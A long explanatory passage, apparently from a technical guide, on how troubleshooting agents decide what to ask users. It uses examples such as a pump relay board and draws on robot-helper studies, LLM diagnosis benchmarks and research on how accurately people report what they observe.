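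When a user reports light print, the system might start by asking for the test page. If that is light too, the system can rule out the program and suggest that the user take out the toner cartridge and put it back. If the next page is still light, the system might suggest a new cartridge. A new cartridge is now slightly less likely to help than it was at the start, because it would also have fixed bad seating, which the user has just tried to fix.

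Because its users are untrained, the system accounts for repairs that fail unnoticed, as when a user doesn't push a network card in fully. It ranks each repair by the probability that the user's attempt will fix the printer, divided by the repair's cost. If a part is at fault with probability 0.5 and users replace it correctly 80% of the time, the attempt has a 0.4 probability of fixing the printer.

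Langseth and Jensen also point out that a repair can be worth trying for the information it provides. For example, asking the user to switch a printer off and on is an easy way to fix many temporary problems, and if it doesn't help, the system can rule them all out at once.

Building such models took experts a lot of work. A team of six or seven people supplied the causes, repairs and probabilities, and the largest model had about 80 repairs and 40 questions. With a purpose-built tool, the team later modelled every problem of another printer in one person-month. A language model can now draft a similar list in seconds for far more kinds of device, but its probabilities may be less reliable than the experts'.

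### Why planners look only one question ahead

To find the best plan, a planner would have to consider every sequence of questions and repairs and every possible answer. Heckerman and colleagues calculate that a device with only five parts and three possible observations produces a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints. If some repairs can fix more than one fault, finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

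De Kleer and Williams's program considers only the next measurement. Heckerman and colleagues' planner assumes that it can ask at most one more question and must then rely on repairs. It compares the expected cost of each possible question with the cost of asking none, takes the best option, updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. It may therefore ask several questions in a row, even though each calculation allows for at most one.

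This shortcut failed in the earlier example of the relay's polarity and contacts, where the agent asked neither of two questions that were useful only together. It can also make the agent ask too early, because it compares asking now with never asking. Suppose a restart costs 1 and fixes the pump with probability 0.5. The remaining probability is split between a relay fault (0.3) and a motor fault (0.2), and replacing either part costs 10. The user can find out whether the relay is at fault at a cost of 2.

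| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Restart, then replace the relay, then the motor | 8 |
| Ask first | 7.7 |
| Restart, and ask only if that fails | 7 |

An agent that compares only the first two plans asks straight away, but half the time the restart would have made the question unnecessary. Langseth and Jensen recommend SACSO's rule, under which the agent asks first only if asking first is also better than trying the most promising repair and asking afterwards.

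Simple rules seem to add little cost on average. Langseth and Jensen compared two ways of ordering repairs in simulations of three devices. One always chose the repair with the highest ratio of probability of success to cost, and recalculated after each failed repair. The other searched more thoroughly. The simple method found a worse order in 4% to 9% of simulations, depending on the device, and in those cases its plan cost 4% to 5% more on average.

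Later researchers looked for faster methods with firmer guarantees. In *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, Chen, Renders and colleagues (2017) sample likely explanations instead of listing them all, and prove that with enough samples their method is highly likely to reach a near-optimal decision. They applied it to a real troubleshooting service. *Cost-Efficient Online Decision Making* (2023) uses data from a contact centre for mobile devices, with 15 possible decisions and 74 symptoms that a customer might see. In about 1,500 simulated calls, its method reached the right decision at a significantly lower cost than the alternatives. The method is designed to find the right decision, and several explanations can lead to the same one. For example, the voltage dip and the static both call for a restart.

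### Selection rules from active learning

Active learning deals with a different shortage, that of labels, by choosing which examples people should label. For example, a developer training a model to recognise active-low relay boards in photographs might have a million photographs but be able to pay people to label only a thousand.

The simplest rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the photograph whose label the current model predicts with the least confidence, for example one to which it assigns a 0.51 probability of being active-low. *Query by committee* trains several models on the labels collected so far and picks the photograph on which their predictions differ most. *Expected error reduction* retrains the model with each possible label for each photograph and estimates how many mistakes the new model would make on the remaining photographs. It weights each estimate by the probability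 of the label and picks the photograph with the lowest expected error. This can be very slow because it retrains the model so many times.

All three rules have a counterpart for questions about a device, but uncertainty sampling works badly there. It would have the agent ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, and an answer can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the fault. Suppose the pump is equally likely to be jammed or without power. A jammed pump hums 95% of the time, and an unpowered one seems to hum 5% of the time, perhaps because something nearby does. The agent can't predict whether the user will hear a hum, and either answer would raise the probability of one fault from 50% to 95%. The agent could instead ask whether the pump sounded quieter than usual yesterday. If users say yes half the time whatever the fault, the answer is just as unpredictable but doesn't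 help the agent identify the fault.

*Expected information gain* corrects for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the fault:

EIG(*x*) = *H*(answer to *x*) − average over faults of *H*(answer to *x*, given the fault).

The question about the hum scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and the one about yesterday's noise scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The measure goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). The measure equals the expected fall in the entropy of the faults, which is the quantity that the General Diagnostic Engine maximises.

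Query by committee transfers better. The possible faults replace the models, each fault implies an answer to each question, and the agent asks the question for which those answers differ most. *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis* (2018) compares several rules of this kind. One splits the list of possible diagnoses as evenly as possible, and another picks the question that should eliminate the most diagnoses on average. A more cautious rule considers only questions that would eliminate some minimum number of diagnoses whatever the answer, and picks the most informative of these. This rule could suit an agent whose probabilities are unreliable, because checking the minimum only requires counting diagnoses.

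Expected error reduction is the closest of the three to the value of information, because it judges a label by how much it is expected to improve the results. For the pump, the agent would measure the expected loss from one decision about one device, instead of the model's expected errors on all the remaining photographs.

In active learning, a label is valuable because it helps the model with photographs it hasn't seen, so a good photograph to label resembles many others. The agent, however, is asking only to help the user with the pump. It should find out which board they have even if the board is rare and no one else will ever ask about it. Once it knows enough to choose the right firmware, it should stop asking, even if another answer would teach it something about relay boards in general.

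A check on a device can also take a second or an hour and may change what the agent is trying to observe, whereas photographs all take about as long to label and aren't changed by labelling. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) points out that an update in active learning often means retraining the model. An agent that asks about a pump only has to revise its beliefs about that pump.

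A developer who collects answers from many users can serve both purposes. The agent can use one user's answer both to choose which firmware to install today and to estimate how common each kind of board is, which gives it a better initial guess for the next user.

### How language models choose questions

A fault-finding program needs a list of faults and probabilities before it can compare questions. Language models can propose both, and Choudhury and colleagues used this to build a system that asks questions by expected information gain. At each turn, their system goes through four steps:

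1. The model suggests a varied list of hypotheses, and the system removes any that contradict the answers so far.
2. The model proposes several questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. For each hypothesis and question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be, and the system calculates the question's expected information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest score and adds the answer to the record.

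They tested it on 20 Questions, a game in which the player identifies something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Across six models and three categories, the success rate with the system was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model chose questions without it. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and for two versions of the system that each left out one part.

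| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full system | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No check of hypotheses against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The calculation helped, since GPT-4o chose much worse questions when it had to judge for itself which was most informative. But the check in the first step mattered even more in two of the three categories. Without it, the model kept suggesting hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, and a question that only distinguishes between impossible hypotheses is wasted. An agent can make the same mistake with the pump if it still suspects the plug after the user has confirmed that the motor is humming.

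More recent systems use the same measure for unclear requests. *CLAIM* (2026), for instance, has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification, and chooses the question after which their answers vary least. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues again found that reducing uncertainty for its own sake leads to unnecessary questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two versions of their agent that did this gave answers about as good as the value-of-information version's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

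*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) describes the closest test for devices. In it, 12 models diagnosed a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. The models saw the readings of all eight sensors at the start. At each turn they guessed the fault, chose one of four actions (such as warming up the boiler), and chose one sensor to read afterwards. The readings came from sensors instead of a user, so the test covers the choice of observation but not the difficulties of asking a person.

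Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest first-guess accuracy, at 61%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed the fewest turns, 1.74 on average. An agent that guessed at random and crossed off wrong guesses would need five, and two small open-weight models did worse than that. The newer Claude 5 Sonnet needed 2.26 turns, so a higher general ranking didn't guarantee a quicker diagnosis. The test did not include the strongest models available today.

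In about half of all turns, the models chose an action that would help confirm their current guess. This was a poor use of a turn, because the simulation showed after each guess whether it was right. The models would have learned more from an action that distinguished between the remaining possible faults. The figure is rough, since another language model classified the actions, and with four actions to choose from, some would match the guess by chance. The same habit would waste a real user's time, because the user would have to walk to the machine to confirm something the agent already believed.

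*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a related danger, that a plausible first diagnosis biases everything that follows. Its troubleshooting agent tracks competing causes and asks a simulated user questions to distinguish between them. With the pump, the agent would ask a question whose answer should differ between a jam and a loss of power, such as whether the motor hums, instead of looking for more signs of a jam.

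An agent can ask for the right observation and still misread the result. When the espresso machine's heating element had failed, the first guess from McCabe and colleagues' models was a thermostat stuck off about 38% of the time, and they made the opposite mistake about 46% of the time. Both faults leave the boiler cold, but the voltage at the heating element distinguishes them, and the models already had that reading.

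Choosing good questions matters more in long sessions. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests models on 126 fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, with an average of 140 entries each. At each turn, the model can ask a simulated user to check one entry or propose a solution, and sessions average about 41 turns. Eight yes-or-no questions could single out one of 140 possibilities if each question halved the list. Questions about real devices rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, but few users would carry out 41 checks.

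Agents can avoid some wasted turns by keeping an explicit list of what is still possible. The espresso test allowed ten turns for nine possible faults, so an agent could always finish in time by crossing off its wrong guesses, but the three open-weight models often ran out of turns. When McCabe and colleagues added the remaining faults to each message, these models ran out in fewer than 8% of attempts, and the largest became about as efficient as Claude 4.5 Haiku.

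## Allowing for wrong, missing and outdated answers

The calculations for choosing a question mostly assumed that the user answers, that the answer is correct, and that the device doesn't change afterward. In practice, the user may be away, look at the wrong light, or describe a pump that someone later unplugs. An agent can still learn from users if it allows for each of these problems.

### From an oracle to a person

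Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied a version of the POMDP in which the agent gets no observations from the world. At each step, the agent either acts or accepts a fixed penalty to consult an "oracle", a person or highly accurate sensor that reveals the exact state. This model suits the pump example if the user is always at the bench and can't mistake what they see.

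Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with office workers. A robot that has lost track of its position can ask the person in the nearest office where it is. The person reports only the robot's location, and the robot decides where to go next. The model is called a human observation provider POMDP, and it describes each person with three numbers:

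- Availability, α, is the probability that the person answers at all.
- Accuracy, η, is the probability that an answer is correct, once the person has given one.
- The cost of asking, λ, is what the robot pays for an answer. It pays nothing if nobody responds, on the assumption that a person who ignored the question wasn't bothered by it.

If a user answers a question with probability α (their availability) and an answer is correct with probability η (their accuracy), the agent gets a correct answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α. For a user with an availability of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, these probabilities are 48%, 12% and 40%.

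Repeating a question to a person also differs from repeating a sensor reading. If a sensor's errors are random, the agent can take several readings and the errors will tend to cancel out. But Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a person who hears the same question again will give the same answer. Their robot chooses the best action other than asking if the person doesn't respond.

Suppose the user in the pump example is right 80% of the time and reports "not running" with the pin high. As calculated earlier, there is then about a 63% chance that the board is active-low. Two matching, independent sensor readings with the same error rate would instead give 87%, and installing the active-low firmware would have an expected loss of about 5 units. An agent that asks the user twice and counts both answers as evidence will also get 87%, but its true expected loss is still 14.7. Asking again may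 correct a slip, such as a glance at the pump just before it started, but it won't help if the user is looking at the wrong pump.

### What silence can tell the agent

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their model on a small problem that can be worked out by hand. A robot heads for one of two rooms, A or B. It reaches the room it aimed for with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and it can't tell which one it is in. Each room has two exits, one that gains 10 points and one that loses 10, and the good exit in room A is the bad one in room B.

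The robot can ask the person in the room which room it is in. The person in room A answers with probability 0.7 and the person in room B with probability 0.4. Their answers are always right, and each one deducts 1 point from the robot's score. If the robot doesn't ask, it assumes it is in the room it aimed for and expects 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. With an oracle that always answered, for the same 1-point deduction, it would expect 9.

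| | Aim for room A | Aim for room B |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625 | 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475 |
| Silence in the intended room | 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Silence in the other room | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 |
| Belief in the intended room after silence | 0.225 / 0.375 = 60% | 0.45 / 0.525 = 86% |
| Expected points | 9 × 0.625 + 10 × 0.225 − 10 × 0.15 = 6.375 | 9 × 0.475 + 10 × 0.45 − 10 × 0.075 = 8.025 |

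The robot does better by heading for the person who is less likely to answer. It takes the wrong exit only if it ends up in the unintended room and nobody there responds. If it aims for room B, it may end up in room A by mistake, but the person in A usually responds, so silence makes it more likely that the robot is in B. The robot also receives fewer answers, and each answer counts against it.

The result still holds if the robot loses 1 point when it waits for an answer that never comes. It then expects 6 points by aiming for A and 7.5 by aiming for B. Asking on the way to B is better than not asking as long as the penalty for a fruitless wait is less than about 5.8 points.

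Silence can even reverse the robot's guess about which room it is in. Suppose the person in room A answered 95% of the time and the person in room B only 10%. If the robot aimed for A and heard nothing, the probability that it was in B would be 0.225 / 0.2625, or 86%.

A user's silence is evidence in the same way, but only if they are more likely to reply in one state than in another. Suppose the agent starts a pump and asks the user whether it is running. The user might reply 90% of the time when it isn't, because they want it fixed, but only 60% of the time when it is. If the probability that the pump was running was 0.7 before the agent asked, silence raises it to 0.28 / 0.31, or about 0.9. If the user is asleep, they are equally unlikely to reply in either case, so the probability stays at 0.7.

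### Learning how reliable people are

The agent rarely knows in advance how available and accurate a person will be. Rosenthal and colleagues' robot estimates both as it works. It sometimes follows its best current plan and sometimes tries a random action, which may be a question. Because it doesn't know exactly where it is, it counts each answer or silence toward every place it might be, weighted by how likely it thinks each place is. It replans only when a statistical test shows that the responses no longer fit its old estimates.

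In the two-room problem, the robot estimated the availabilities at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs to get close, but recalculated its plan only 20 to 30 times. Earlier methods needed thousands or even a million recalculations for a problem of similar size. The estimates can remain slightly wrong however long the robot continues, because it still attributes part of someone else's silence to a person who always answers.

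The robot also scored lower while it was learning, averaging 3.0 points per run compared with 5.6 for one that knew the true values. Rosenthal and colleagues don't link these averages to one set of availabilities, which may be why both are below the 8.025 in the table.

One user won't answer enough questions about a pump to show how accurate their answers are, so a developer would have to combine answers from many users and check them against what turned out to be true. With 100 checked answers and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With ten, the standard error is about 13 points, which is too large to tell whether users' accuracy is above about 69%, the level at which asking becomes better than building for both boards.

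The same problem arises in active learning, where the people who label examples are often called teachers. A teacher may skip some examples, mislabel others, or charge more than other teachers. The learner therefore has to choose a teacher as well as an example, weighing each teacher's chance of giving a correct label against the price. It can also buy several cheap labels for the same example. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

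The agent may have a similar choice of whom to ask. In the pump example, asking a user who is right 80% of the time has an expected total cost of 8.2 units, so an electrician who is always right is the better choice at any price below 8.2. If the electrician charges 6 but responds only half the time, the agent can try the electrician first and fall back on the user. If the delay does no harm, the expected cost is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8.2 = 7.1.

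### Answering a drone's questions

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner that allows for wrong and missing answers. In the study, 36 people each helped a simulated drone find a moving target within 15 minutes. Each participant could switch between seven camera views and draw landmarks, such as a farm, on a shared map. The drone could then ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target was north of the farm, with a small penalty for each question. Each participant tried three ways of helping, and the drone also made 40 searches alone.

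| Help from the person | Searches in which the drone caught the target |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| Answers questions only | 77.8% |
| Volunteers information only | 88.9% |
| Does both | 97.2% |

Answers to the drone's questions helped a great deal, but information that people volunteered helped more. A person who saw the target cross a river could report it at once, even if the drone was asking about the farm. A volunteered message could also contain more detail than a "yes" or "no". An agent that asks whether a pump is running should therefore also let the user report other observations, such as a smell of burning.

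People answered only 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said the questions were hard to notice. Those who gave more accurate information caught the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation in capture times. Burks and colleagues found no clear link between availability and results.

The planner treats errors as random, but some weren't. One person knowingly gave the drone a false location to draw it away from a town where it kept searching. Another named the wrong landmark as the target's location, but the drone corrected the mistake by asking follow-up questions and caught the target.

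Burks and colleagues also varied the true accuracy of simulated helpers and the accuracy the planner assumed. The drone did slightly better when the planner underestimated the helpers' accuracy than when it overestimated it.

### Waiting for help at the lift

*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes two weeks in which a robot called CoBot-2 ran errands at Carnegie Mellon University. It could find its own way but had no arms, so it asked people to press the lift buttons and load its cargo. It completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent about a quarter of that time waiting for people, including 62 minutes for help with the lift and 78 minutes at the start or end of a task.

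Inside the lift, the robot asked someone to tell it when they reached the right floor. If the person was wrong, the robot found out as soon as it left, because a sensor read a marker on the ceiling outside each lift door. It then asked for help to get back in. A wrong answer meant one extra lift ride, so the robot could rely on strangers' answers. Veloso and colleagues later taught it to read the floor number with its camera and to ask only if that failed.

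The robot had fixed rules for when nobody responded. If nobody had helped with the lift after five minutes, it emailed the research team. If nobody pressed "Done" at the end of a task, it recorded the task as complete and left. Assuming completion is reasonable after delivering a spoken message, but it would be dangerous for an agent to treat silence as a "yes" after asking whether the power was off.

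People helped less readily as the robot became familiar. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) reports an average wait of one minute over 66 trips between floors, when people were still following the robot around out of curiosity. In a later trial, the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it gave up and went to look for someone in an office. An agent that measures how available people are in its first week will therefore probably overestimate it. The CoBots stayed in use despite this, and passed 1,000 kilometers after three years (Spice, 2014, *Carnegie Mellon's CoBot Robots Reach 1,000-Kilometer Milestone of Autonomous Operation*).

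Asking people for help can make them less willing to help later. In a survey of 50 people, Rosenthal and Veloso found that willingness to help depended on how recently and how often the robot had asked, and on whether the person was in a meeting. If someone left their office to help and found another person already at the lift, only 47% would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there. People may react similarly when an agent asks them to check something that its own log already showed. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, by Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, separates how helpful a person generally is from how convenient the moment is, so that a robot doesn't conclude that someone is unhelpful because it once asked at a bad time.

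Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a rule for how long the robot should wait at the lift from a problem about renting or buying skis. The robot waits until the loss from waiting equals the loss from the alternative, then switches. In the pump example, suppose the agent has already asked its question, each idle hour is a loss of 1 unit, and building for both boards is a loss of 10. The agent would wait ten hours and then build for both. Its total loss would be at most 20 units, when building immediately would have limited it to 10, so the loss is never more than twice that of the best choice in hindsight. The rule needs no estimate of when the user will reply, but if the agent knows that nearly everyone who replies does so within an hour, it should give up much sooner.

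### How often people misreport what they see

Researchers can measure how often people misreport their blood sugar, because the meter stores each reading. Chae, Reith and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of verbal self-reported blood glucose in teenagers with type I diabetes*, compared spoken reports with meter records at a ski camp. Twenty teenagers told staff their readings several times a day, without knowing that anyone would later check their meters. Of 394 reports, 53 (13.5%) were wrong. In 30 of those, the teenager had reported a number without doing a test.

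Five of the teenagers made 39 of the 53 errors. If everyone reported about 20 readings, those five were wrong about 40% of the time and the others about 5%, so the average accuracy of 86.5% describes almost nobody in the group. If users of a device varied as much, a single mistake would raise the probability that the user belongs to the unreliable quarter from 25% to 73% (0.25 × 0.4 / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05)).

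Written records can be less accurate than spoken reports. In *Feasibility and effectiveness of self-monitoring of blood glucose among insulin-dependent patients*, a trial in Rwanda, 55.3% of the entries in patients' log books matched the meter's readings. *Challenges in Blood Pressure Self-Measurement* mentions earlier studies in which misreporting affected up to half of home blood-pressure readings, and recommends sending readings directly from the device.

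Unlike the owner of a pump, patients may have reasons to hide a bad reading. Reading a self-test result is closer to looking at a status light. In *Field evaluation of capillary blood and oral-fluid HIV self-tests*, 528 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo read 6,336 tests. They misread 15.2% and could not interpret another 4.0%. In *Evaluation of the Practicability of Biosynex Antigen Self-Test COVID-19 AG+*, people misread only 3.8% of 530 tests.

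Accuracy in these studies depended heavily on which result the test showed. People misread about a quarter of the HIV tests that had failed to work and could not interpret another fifth. In the COVID tests, people mistook 10.8% of the invalid results for positive ones, but misread only one of 216 positive results. *Performance and usability evaluation of the INSTI HIV self-test in Kenya* found that all 91 participants recognised clear positive, negative and invalid results, but 60 were unsure about a faint positive. Similarly, a user may be very reliable at reporting whether a bright light is on but poor at judging whether a dim one is flickering.

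A single accuracy figure hides such differences. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, instead record how often people mistake each state for each of the others. They estimate these rates by showing people known states and counting their answers. They also count how often people can't decide between several states. An agent could learn this from users who say "I'm not sure".

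These details can change how useful an answer is. Suppose the user in the pump example is still right 80% of the time, but errs only by failing to hear a quiet pump that is running. A report of "running" is then always true. The expected loss when the agent asks falls from 8.2 to 7 units, because the agent can install the active-high firmware without risk after "running" and needs to build for both boards only after "not running".

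Callers can also contradict themselves. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, studied 375 emergency calls in Western Australia that the call-taker had treated as a cardiac arrest. In 32 of them, the caller said at some point that the patient was breathing, and in 15 of those the caller also said that the patient was not. Twenty-two of the 32 patients were in cardiac arrest. The study left out calls that the call-taker had treated as something else, so these figures don't measure how often callers in general are wrong. But they show why an agent should record a "yes" together with everything else the user says.

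### Reports that go out of date

A correct report can become wrong when someone changes the device. If the user says the pump is silent and then pushes in a loose plug, the agent no longer knows whether the pump is silent, but it still knows which relay board the user has. Breese and Heckerman use the term *persistence* for the assumption that anything an action doesn't affect stays the same.

They apply it by making two copies of their model of the device, one for before the action and one for after. The copies share the parts the action doesn't change and the way each part responds to its causes. Old reports belong to the "before" copy and affect beliefs about the present only through what the copies share.

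The printer icon on a computer screen should turn grey when the network connection fails, but it might be stuck on grey, be stuck on normal, or show the opposite state. Suppose the network is down with probability 0.3, and the icon is stuck on grey with probability 0.05 and otherwise works. If the user reports a grey icon, the probability that it is stuck rises to 0.05 / 0.335, or about 15%. The user then restores the connection. The report of the icon's colour is now out of date, but it is still evidence that the icon is stuck. The agent should therefore expect the icon to return to normal with a probability of about 85%, rather than the 95% it would have expected without the report. If the icon stays grey, the agent shouldn't be quick to conclude that the repair failed, because the icon may be stuck.

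Two copies of a model take longer to compute, so Breese and Heckerman also offer a shortcut for changes to a device's configuration. The agent discards earlier reports about anything the change could affect and keeps its conclusions about the parts themselves. For the pump, the agent can use the same idea to work out which questions it has to ask again.

| Earlier report | After the user pushes in the plug | After the user replaces the relay board |
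|---|---|---|
| "The pump is silent" | Ask again | Ask again |
| "The jumper on the relay board is set to high" | Still holds | Ask again |
| "The pump's label says 12 volts" | Still holds | Still holds |

Changing the device can be worthwhile even if it makes the user's earlier reports outdated. Breese and Heckerman simulated a troubleshooter for network printing that could suggest a temporary change, such as printing on a local printer to see whether the computer was at fault. This troubleshooter took an average of 13.4 minutes to solve a problem, compared with 14.4 minutes for one that never suggested such changes.

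Their method assumes that an action has exactly the effect it was meant to have. When a user carries out the action, the agent has only the user's report of what happened. The teenagers who reported tests they hadn't done are an extreme case, but a user may also honestly believe that a plug is fully in when it isn't. The agent should treat "I've pushed it in" as another report that can be wrong, and look for a result that confirms it, such as a power light coming on.

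Some reports also go out of date even when nothing has been repaired. If someone moves the hose on 5% of days, a report that it is in the bucket has a 60% chance of still being true after ten days. The agent should note when each report arrived. Before it relies on a fact that can change, it should ask again, but it doesn't have to do this for the voltage on a label.

### Checking a doubtful report

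If a report may be wrong, the agent has four ways to deal with it other than repeating the question:

1. Compare the report with a log or sensor. If the user says the pump is off but a current sensor shows that it is drawing power, one of them is wrong.
2. Ask for a different observation that has the same cause. If the user can't hear the pump, they can check whether water is coming out of the hose.
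3. Ask someone else, without telling them what the first person said.
4. Choose an action that is safe whether or not the report is true.

The log takes none of the user's time, so the agent should usually check it first. Emergency call-handlers have a similar check, because they can sometimes hear the patient over the phone. In *All sorts of colours of emotions*, a call-handler describes callers who say the patient is breathing when the sound in the background is agonal breathing, the irregular gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest. Less experienced call-handlers said callers could easily persuade them. According to the review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, dispatchers say they trust the caller's account of breathing until something proves it wrong.

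Whether an agent should ask a second question can depend on how surprising the first answer was. In the pump example, a surprising report of "not running" with the pin high would lead the agent to build for both boards, for a loss of 10. It could instead set the pin low and ask again. The pump should now do the opposite, so the user would be making a new observation. If the user's errors on the two looks are independent, asking again reduces the expected loss to about 9.2, including 2 for the question itself, so the agent should ask. If the user had first reported "running", as expected, installing the active-high firmware would have had an expected loss of only 3.9. A second question would have raised that to about 5.4, so the agent should accept that answer.

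Reversing the pin can also reveal a problem that affects both observations. If the user reports "not running" at both settings, the answers don't fit either kind of board. The pump may have no power, or the user may be looking at the wrong pump.

The second observation has to be one that would differ if the report were wrong. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* quotes a call in which the caller said that an unresponsive patient was breathing. The dispatcher asked whether the patient's chest was moving. The caller said it was and, when asked whether it was moving properly, replied "I would think so". The dispatcher then stopped following the cardiac arrest procedure. But agonal gasps can also move the chest, so the answer did little to rule out an arrest. Similarly, asking whether the relay clicked won't show whether the pump is running,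 because the relay clicks even if the pump is unplugged.

*Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, cites a study in which poor assessment of breathing accounted for more than half of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed. Dispatch rules therefore call for an action that is reasonable whether or not the patient is in cardiac arrest. If a patient is unconscious and the caller is unsure about their breathing, the call-taker treats it as a cardiac arrest and gives instructions for chest compressions. Of 56 such "unsure" calls in Perera and colleagues' study, 43 were real arrests. The other 13 patients may have received compressions they didn't need, but the risk of harm from those is low compared with that of leaving a real arrest untreated.

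## Wording a request the user can carry out

The wording of a question can lead to a wrong answer. If the agent in the pump example asks "Is the relay active-low?", the user has to understand the term and be able to check. A user who can do neither may still say yes, perhaps because the word "low" appears somewhere on the board. The agent gets a more useful answer by asking only what the user sees or hears and working out the polarity itself.

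### From an unknown to a request

The agent can turn an unknown fact into a request in six steps:

1. Find something the user can see, hear or feel that differs between the possible hidden states.
2. Name the object by its place, colour or printed label, so the user doesn't look at the wrong one.
3. Say when to look and for how long.
4. Change only one thing, and say who changes it.
5. List the possible results in everyday words, including "can't tell".
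6. Say briefly why the answer matters.

For the relay board, the agent could set the pin high, keep it there and send this message:

> I can't tell whether your relay board turns the pump on with a high signal or a low one, and the wrong choice could leave the pump running all day. Please unplug the pump, stand it in water and put the end of the hose in a bucket. Then plug it in, watch the end of the hose for ten seconds and unplug it again. Did water come out (yes, no or not sure)? Please mention anything else you noticed.

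Because the pin stays high, it doesn't matter whether the user takes one minute or twenty to reach the pump. If the agent set the pin high for only ten seconds when it sent the message, the user might arrive too late and truthfully report that nothing happened. If the user reported no water, the agent would set the pin low and ask them to look again, in case the pump has no power.

Other requests go wrong in similar ways.

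| Poor request | What can go wrong | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the pump working?" | A jammed pump hums, so the user may say yes | "Is water coming out of the hose?" |
| "Check the status LED." | The user may check the wrong light and doesn't know what to report | "Is the small light beside the USB socket lit, dark or blinking?" |
| "Try another power supply and a new relay." | If the pump starts, nobody knows which change helped | "Please change only the power supply. Does the pump start?" |

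When users offer a diagnosis, the agent should ask what they saw or heard. "The relay is dead" could mean that the relay didn't click, that its light stayed dark, or that the pump was silent for some other reason.

Offering "can't tell" as an option can make asking more useful, because it helps the agent know which answers to rely on. In the earlier calculation, the user was right 80% of the time, and asking had an expected loss of 8.2 units. Suppose the errors arise because the user can't tell in 40% of cases and guesses at random, and half of those guesses are right. If the user chooses "can't tell" in all those cases instead, the remaining answers are all correct. The agent installs the right firmware after those answers and builds for both boards after "can't tell", so the expected loss falls to 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 units.

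### Descriptions that fit only one thing

A request fails if the user can't tell which object the agent means. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem with small robots that assembled IKEA tables. The robots ran into a failure about every two minutes, for example when a table leg slipped out of a gripper or lay out of reach. They detected the failure by comparing motion-capture data with their plan, worked out what a person could do about it, and then had to put the request into words.

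One of their methods picked the sentence that best fitted the action the robot wanted. This favours short sentences, because each added phrase is one more thing that may fit badly. Another method picked the sentence that a listener was most likely to interpret as the intended action:

score = (how well the sentence fits the intended action) / (the sum of how well it fits every possible action).

Suppose there are two white legs, one on a black table and one on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. "The white leg" scores 0.9 for each. Adding "that is on the black table" multiplies the score by 0.9 for the correct leg and by 0.1 for the other, which gives 0.81 and 0.09. The first method chooses the short phrase because 0.9 is more than 0.81. The second method chooses the long phrase because it gives the listener a 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 90% chance of picking the correct leg,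 compared with 50% for the short phrase.

Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. Participants saw a picture of the scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| How the request was chosen | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template with part numbers | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
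| Best fit to the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
| Most likely to be understood | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | A sentence with the leg, its position and where to put it | 94% |

Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous prepositions, such as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it. The gap between 64% and 94% shows how much the robots' small vocabulary limited them, a limit that today's language models don't have.

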